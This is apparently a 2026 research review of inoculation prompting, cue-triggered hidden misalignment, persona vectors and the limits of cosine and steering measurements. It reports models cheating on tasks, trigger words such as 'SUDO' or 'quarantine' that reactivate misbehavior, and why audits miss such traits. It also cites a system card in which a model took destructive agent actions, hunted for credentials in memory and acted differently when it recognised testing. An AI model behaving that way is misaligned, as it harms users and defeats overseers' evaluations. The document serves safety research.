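Researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude. The tests left out the training prompt, so they measured how much inoculation reduces misbehavior by default but didn't measure how much returns with a cue. The result is therefore compatible with conditional misalignment.

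Production training may still leave less misalignment hidden. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, often after reasoning in writing. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions when fine-tuning inoculated models on wrong trivia answers, then restored the training prompt to test for misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with it. When they deleted the reasoning but kept the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3%, so the content of the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

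Misbehavior also spread beyond its intended context in a more deliberate attempt to confine it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about a special mode in which AIs may misbehave, though they behave well everywhere else. They named the mode with an invented token so that the name had no earlier associations. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that placed it in that mode. Without the earlier documents, the same fine-tuning produced risky advice in 49% of answers and broad misalignment in 41%. The table shows the results with the documents, under prompts that never contained the invented token.

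| System prompt during testing | Risky advice | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" removed nearly all the protection. Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts gave the same rates, 0% and 2%, so the cues don't cause misbehavior by themselves.

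O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for harmful advice. The model often still misbehaved when they negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms, though this varied between runs. When they also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, those instructions became an unintended partial trigger, which a standard safety test would probably miss.

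### Internal states predict the triggers

A prompt about truth-seeking is worded very differently from one about malice, so similar wording can't fully explain which prompts become triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, always with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. Part of that increase may be obedience, since the instruction asks for malice, but obedience is less likely to explain the increase after less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips.

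For each system prompt s, Kwon and colleagues measured how closely the model's state resembled its state during the harmful training:

similarity(s) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, s), h̄_train)

Here h(q, s) is the activation on the last token before the answer, and h̄_train is the average activation at the same point in the inoculated training examples. They compared this measure with the similarity between the text of each prompt and the training instruction, as measured by a separate language model. They also ran the test on models inoculated against writing in capital letters. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the suppressed behavior each one brought back.

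| Behavior and model size | Rank correlation, internal states | Rank correlation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably fails for capitals because an instruction against using them resembles an instruction to use them. The internal measure had an advantage because the researchers could choose the layer where it worked best, although they compared layers on a held-out set of prompts.

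Kwon and colleagues state that their results are correlational. The activations just before an answer may already encode what the model will write, so their resemblance to the training state could reflect the upcoming misbehavior rather than cause it. This seems especially likely for capitals, where the best layers were at the end of the network, while for misalignment they were nearer the middle. A causal test would shift the activations toward the training state under a harmless prompt and check whether the misbehavior appears.

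### Persona switching

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a hidden trait and tracked it with a persona vector. Their paper, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, distinguishes a model's character, the lasting disposition it learns, from its persona, the behavior it shows in a particular context. In their account, a model can have a bad character that stays dormant until a cue activates the matching persona.

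In an experiment called persona switching, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were fine-tuned on 500 evil answers and 500 good answers to the same questions. Questions with evil answers began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO". The fine-tuned models' scores for evil stayed near those of the original models without the trigger and rose sharply with it. In Qwen, the projection on the evil persona vector followed the same pattern.

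A persona vector can give a normal reading in a model that has learned to be evil when a trigger word appears. The evidence that such a model has a dormant evil character is weaker. The projection comes from activations on the answers themselves, so it would probably rise whenever the model writes evil text, whatever the reason. The training also taught the switch directly by pairing each question with both an evil and a normal answer, so the model may have learned a rule about one word rather than a general disposition that the word triggers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from activations is correlational.

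### Making the model consistent

If a model shows a misaligned trait only in certain contexts, identity training could extend its good default behavior to those contexts, or it could spread the trait to all the others.

The first outcome is possible with the right training target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained three inoculated models to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as they had given without it. Misalignment fell to nearly zero with the prompt and stayed near zero without it. Paraphrases of the prompt and indirect cues also became much less effective at triggering misalignment.

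However, consistency training doesn't always help. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied several methods to models they had already made misaligned. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Gautam and colleagues had good default answers for the model to copy, which a model misaligned by default can't provide.

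Developers can also avoid giving the model a textual cue. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with a removable LoRA. They trained one LoRA on the bad trait alone, kept it attached and unchanged while training a second on the mixed data, then discarded the first. Models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved when a prompt negated the original instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The simplest version of the adapter method left no such triggers in three setups, and an automated search found none either.

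The second LoRA might still contain something that produces the trait only when combined with the first. Riché and colleagues suggest that anything it learns about the trait will stop working once the first LoRA is discarded. Reattaching the first LoRA to the finished model and comparing the result with the first LoRA alone would show how much of the trait remains.

### What a low default reading can miss

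Even a long test in ordinary conversations can miss a hidden trait. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a cue, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those cases. A test of 800 randomly chosen requests would produce 0.2 misaligned answers on average, and about 82% of such tests would produce none. The average projection on a persona vector would also barely change.

Kwon's measure could make the search more efficient by ranking candidate prompts before the model answers any of them. But it requires the training examples or the inoculation prompt, which an outside auditor may not have, and the auditor would still need to think of a prompt that works.

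A low default reading also can't show whether the assistant or another character is speaking once the cue appears. The Assistant Axis could help distinguish the two, but neither Kwon and colleagues nor Su and colleagues measured it. A much larger drop along the axis under the cue than under a harmless cue of similar form would suggest that another character is speaking. If the model stayed near the assistant end while misbehaving, the trait would be more closely tied to the assistant, although still limited to one context.

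Researchers could also use inoculated models to check tests of integration, as a counterpart to the malicious character from Open Character Training. A sound test should classify an inoculated model's hidden trait as separate. Researchers could then train the inoculated model to adopt a harmless new character and measure its misbehavior with and without the cue. If misbehavior increased without the cue, identity training would have made the trait part of the model's default behavior. If it decreased with the cue, the training would have weakened the trait or its link to the cue.

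## How far the geometric readings can be trusted

A reading can be low even when a model has the trait, if the trait appears only after a cue. When the trait is active, a cosine or steering result can still be misleading. Several 2026 studies tested these measurements directly, mostly on ordinary traits and characters rather than on misaligned models.

### How large a cosine has to be

Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size. The squared entries of a vector of length one add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and the vector's cosine with any axis is its entry on that axis. The Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters have 5,120 dimensions, so the chance level is about 0.014.

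A cosine of 0.1 is about seven times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small, because only 1% of one vector's squared length (the cosine squared) lies along the other.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines in this range between a misaligned-persona direction and the Assistant Axis, +0.10 in a Llama model and +0.13 in a Qwen model. Cosines with a random vector stayed below 0.05 in magnitude. The paper describes the two directions as nearly perpendicular and concludes that the persona direction is distinct from the assistant direction. That is reasonable, but someone looking for integration could cite the same numbers as overlap well above chance. Nadaf's persona subspace had a much higher average cosine with the Assistant Axis, 0.565, perhaps partly because a four-dimensional subspace can come closer to an axis than a single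 direction can.

Small cosines can also be inconsistent with what we know about a model's training. Developers train the assistant to refuse harmful requests, yet the refusal direction had slightly negative cosines with the Assistant Axis (−0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen). A cosine this small is weak evidence of how closely two behaviors are connected.

When trait vectors overlap, steering with one can still change another trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of combining personality vectors, steering with a "nervous" vector raised a model's nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, an increase 18% as large. If steering a misaligned trait changes the assistant's behavior by a similar fraction of the change in the trait itself, overlap between the vectors may fully explain the change in behavior.

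### Shared directions and whitening

Random directions are a poor baseline because real activations cluster, sometimes extremely tightly. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of bias tests for language representations, sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven models. The average cosine between two GPT-2 vectors was 0.997, so nearly all of them pointed in almost the same direction.

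Vectors can have a high cosine similarity because they share a large component. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the shared part (10, 0, 0) they are perpendicular. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis mostly avoid this problem because they are differences between averages, and the subtraction removes most of the shared component.

A second problem remains, which is that activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two trait vectors may both lean toward a direction of large variation, perhaps one that reflects the length of an answer, and have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to the traits. Whitening corrects for this uneven variation:

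whitened cosine(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √( uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the assistant direction (1, 0, 0) and the misaligned direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) had a cosine of 0.6. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first entry as along the others. Whitening divides the first entry of each vector by 10, which gives (0.1, 0, 0) and (0.06, 0.8, 0) and lowers the cosine to 0.07. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar drop when they whitened the personas from financial and sports advice.

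A study of integration should report both the raw and the whitened cosine. Steering adds a vector to the ordinary activations, so the raw cosine determines how much steering along one direction changes the reading on the other. The whitened cosine is better for judging whether two traits have more in common than the model's usual variation would produce.

Whitening also depends on the text used to estimate Σ. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used 600 prompts, half harmful and half ordinary. The resulting 600 activations can vary along at most 599 directions, while a typical language model has thousands. Whitening requires some variation in every direction, so the paper added a small constant to Σ. That constant alone sets the scale in the directions the activations don't cover, and because it is small, whitening greatly magnifies those directions.

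*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) raises a more basic objection to cosines. Researchers can stretch some coordinates at one layer of a network and undo the change in the next layer's weights, which changes the cosines but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. In tests on image-recognition networks, more uneven stretching distorted the cosines more. The paper treats whitening as a standard way to fix the coordinates. The problem is probably milder in language models, which rescale each activation to a standard size before every layer, so uneven stretching would usually change the output.

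### Perpendicular vectors with similar effects

Two directions can be nearly perpendicular even when the behaviors they control are not independent. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found an example involving sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They built a steering vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, then compared it with vectors that Lu and colleagues had published for three critical roles: a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge. The role vectors were built without sycophancy data, and their cosines with the sycophancy vector were all below 0.17 in magnitude.

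The test had 300 philosophy questions in which the user gave an opinion and the model chose between two answers. The researchers measured the model's preference for the answer that agreed with the user as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose that answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B chose it 84% of the time.

| Steering vector | Gemma: change in preference | Gemma: change in agreeing answers (points) | Qwen: change in preference | Qwen: change in agreeing answers (points) |
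|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the role vectors changed the preference 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors had little effect there. In Qwen, the effects of random vectors varied widely, and at the strength used for the purpose-built vector they lowered the preference by 1.10 on average, more than half of that vector's effect. Some of the apparent control over sycophancy in Qwen may therefore be a reaction to any large disturbance. The judge vector also changed few of Qwen's actual choices, despite its large effect on the preference.

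The signs of the cosines make the Gemma result more striking. The purpose-built vector points toward sycophancy, so the researchers subtracted it to make the model less sycophantic. They added the role vectors, whose cosines with the purpose-built vector were zero or slightly positive in Gemma. Based on the cosines alone, adding them should have left sycophancy unchanged or raised it slightly.

Two vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still have the same effect if most of what they contain doesn't affect later layers. Suppose later layers respond only to the first entry of an activation. Adding (1, 3, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 3), although their cosine is only 0.1. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models and five traits, and found that adding perpendicular components to a steering vector, or extracting it by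 another method, gave geometrically different vectors whose effects on behavior the researchers couldn't tell apart. The paper concludes that successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents a particular concept.

Kelkar and colleagues note that a low cosine shows only that two vectors are geometrically separate. The role vectors might reduce sycophancy through the same later mechanism as the purpose-built vector or through a different one. For the same reason, a misaligned trait could be integrated even if its direction is perpendicular to the assistant's, so the near-zero cosines that Weckauff and colleagues found between harmful behavior and self-description do not rule out integration.

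Researchers can at least check whether a vector is consistent before interpreting it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that a vector steers more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in the same direction as their average, and when the activations with and without the trait form clearly separated groups. If the differences point in very different directions, their average may not represent any single trait, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis means little.

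### Character information that cosine underestimates

Cosine similarity can also miss much of the information about which character a model is playing. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play 30 characters in 15-turn conversations. They tried to identify the character from the activation just before each answer.

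One method was to find the ten activations with the highest cosine similarity and check which characters they came from. Another was to train a probe on the full activation. The researchers also repeated the cosine method using only ten dimensions, chosen either from the probe or by principal component analysis. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
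|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Probe, all dimensions | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

Using ten well-chosen dimensions closed more than half of the gap between cosine and the probe. Using ten principal components did slightly worse than using every dimension, which suggests that the largest variation in these activations has little to do with character. Subtracting the average activation or removing the strongest shared components didn't help either. Sun and colleagues didn't try full whitening.

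The result doesn't carry over directly to persona vectors. Sun and colleagues compared single activations, which reflect the topic and wording of one conversation, while a persona vector averages over many answers. Lu and colleagues ran their principal component analysis on similar averages, so the main component they found is more likely to reflect character. Sun and colleagues' result is a clearer reason not to identify a character from its position on one axis, such as the Assistant Axis.

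Researchers also need examples labeled by character to find the ten useful dimensions. They have these for a pirate or a doctor, but not for an unknown misaligned character that appeared during training. Sun and colleagues didn't intervene on the dimensions, so their results don't show whether the models use them.

### Predicting behavior from a vector's geometry

If geometry reveals how a trait fits into a model, it should help predict how the model behaves when researchers steer that trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested this in an audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the model showed it weakly but steering increased it, and intractable if the method didn't work. A regression on the full persona vectors of 32 traits predicted the results for held-out traits with a rank correlation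 of 0.58 to 0.61.

That relationship is real but moderate, and a simpler test did well without any vectors. It scores the model's ordinary answers for the trait and checks whether the model refused to produce examples. This gave the same label as the full steering experiment for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss, but the test had an advantage because the labels depend partly on those same ordinary scores. The audit recommends using this test first and treating geometry as confirmation.

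Cosines also poorly predicted what happens when two traits are active together. The audit steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone, and the vectors in these pairs had an average cosine of 0.24. In the 64 pairs where both traits stayed strong, the average was 0.13. Similar vectors were therefore somewhat more likely to interfere with each other than to reinforce each other. All 40 weakened pairs consisted of two steerable traits, though a natural trait sometimes suppressed its partner.

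A failed extraction doesn't show that a trait is missing either. The researchers couldn't get an evil vector from gpt-oss because it refused to write evil examples. They instead extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore ethical limits, then added it to the original model. The original's evil score reached about 62 out of 100, although scores varied widely, and in some answers its written reasoning turned back toward refusal. So a well-trained assistant may be the hardest model to extract a misaligned direction from, even if its later layers still respond to one.

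The audit did not include random vectors of the same length, so some of its steering effects may not be specific to the traits.

### Layer, token position and prompts

The choice of layer can reverse a result. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* reports the whitened cosine between its safety direction and a second direction at every layer from 0 to 34. The cosine starts at +0.47, passes through zero near layer 9, reaches −0.23 at layer 30 and rises to −0.05 at layer 34. Depending on the layer they chose, researchers could report from the same model and data that the directions overlap, are unrelated or oppose each other. Part of the trend may come from whitening, since each layer has its own covariance matrix.

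The best layer varies by model. In the audit of 53 traits, steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss. Two directions also have to come from the same layer to be compared, but the best layer for steering a trait may not be the one where the assistant is most distinct from other characters. Researchers can avoid picking whichever layer gives a convenient result by fixing the layer in advance or by reporting results for every layer.

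Readings also depend on token position, which may be one reason the two studies of character space got different results on whether its dimensionality rises or falls. Readings can also become less accurate during a conversation. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, accuracy within the ten useful dimensions fell between the first and last turns from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, but stayed level in Qwen. A reading could therefore drop over a long conversation because the measurement has become less accurate, even if the character hasn't weakened.

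The assistant direction differs between languages, and fine-tuning can rotate a truth direction, so researchers may need to extract directions again for each setting. A reading may also stop tracking a trait if developers train the model to keep that reading low, because the model can learn to express the trait in another way.

### Readings on deployed models

AI companies have begun to report internal readings in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a section on how the model internally conflates role-play with deception. If a model represents the two similarly, its deception reading could rise when it is only playing a role.

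The most relevant results come from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, Anthropic used persona vectors to study why the model sometimes took destructive actions while working as an agent. Steering toward traits such as perfectionism and caution made the model deliberate more and reduced destructive actions by about 5 to 6%. Without steering, the readings for these traits dropped during the five actions before a destructive one. Together, the two results are better evidence than either alone that the traits influence behavior, but they don't show whether the traits belong to the model's identity.

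Another experiment in the card shows why testing a single steering strength isn't enough. Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered doing it. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused. In other cases, moderate strengthening increased the misbehavior, and only higher strengths made the model mostly refuse.

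Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The ten most similar emotion vectors support this, since all were negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Their cosines were only about 0.13, so the evidence is the consistent pattern rather than any one value. Similarly, in a test of integration, steering toward a misaligned trait might strengthen the assistant's objections to it, and the resulting good behavior could be mistaken for proof that the trait is separate.

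The card also reports a problem for any study that compares a model before and after identity training. The effect of steering a given feature often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behavior and how much its activation had shifted. A higher reading after training may therefore not mean more of the same behavior. In some cases, Anthropic learned more by searching the training data for key phrases from the behavior, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded similar behavior.

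Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's vector for this awareness was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with a second method, which turns activations into short text descriptions. Later cards combine several tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examines each test transcript with interpretability tools and a judge scores the findings. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A persona reading from a test may therefore describe how the assistant acts when it thinks it is being tested.

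No 2026 system card appears to report a reading on the Assistant Axis or a test of whether a misaligned trait is tied to a deployed model's representation of itself.

### Which readings bear on which sign

The table sets each kind of reading against the four signs of integration.

| Reading | Sign of integration | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between trait and assistant directions | Overlap | Whether they share more than unrelated traits do, at a given layer | Whether the trait is active, or whether the behaviors depend on each other |
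| Projection on a persona vector or misaligned-persona feature | Joint activation, when measured alongside the assistant | How strongly the trait is present in each conversation | Which character has the trait, or whether an untested cue would activate it |
| Projection on the Assistant Axis | Joint activation, when measured alongside the trait | Whether the model has moved away from its default character | Which character it has moved toward |
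| Map of many characters | Overlap | Whether the assistant has moved more than other characters | Whether it moved because it took on the trait, unless the map includes suitable misaligned characters |
| Truth probe | Joint activation, indirectly | Whether false claims register as true when the model isn't asked to play a role | Whether the belief belongs to the assistant or to every character |
| Steering and ablation | Causal influence | Whether changing the trait or the assistant affects the other | Whether the direction represents the concept it is named after |
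| Direction for self-description | Endorsement | Whether the model's activations differ when it describes itself as misaligned | Whether that description affects its behavior, without an intervention |
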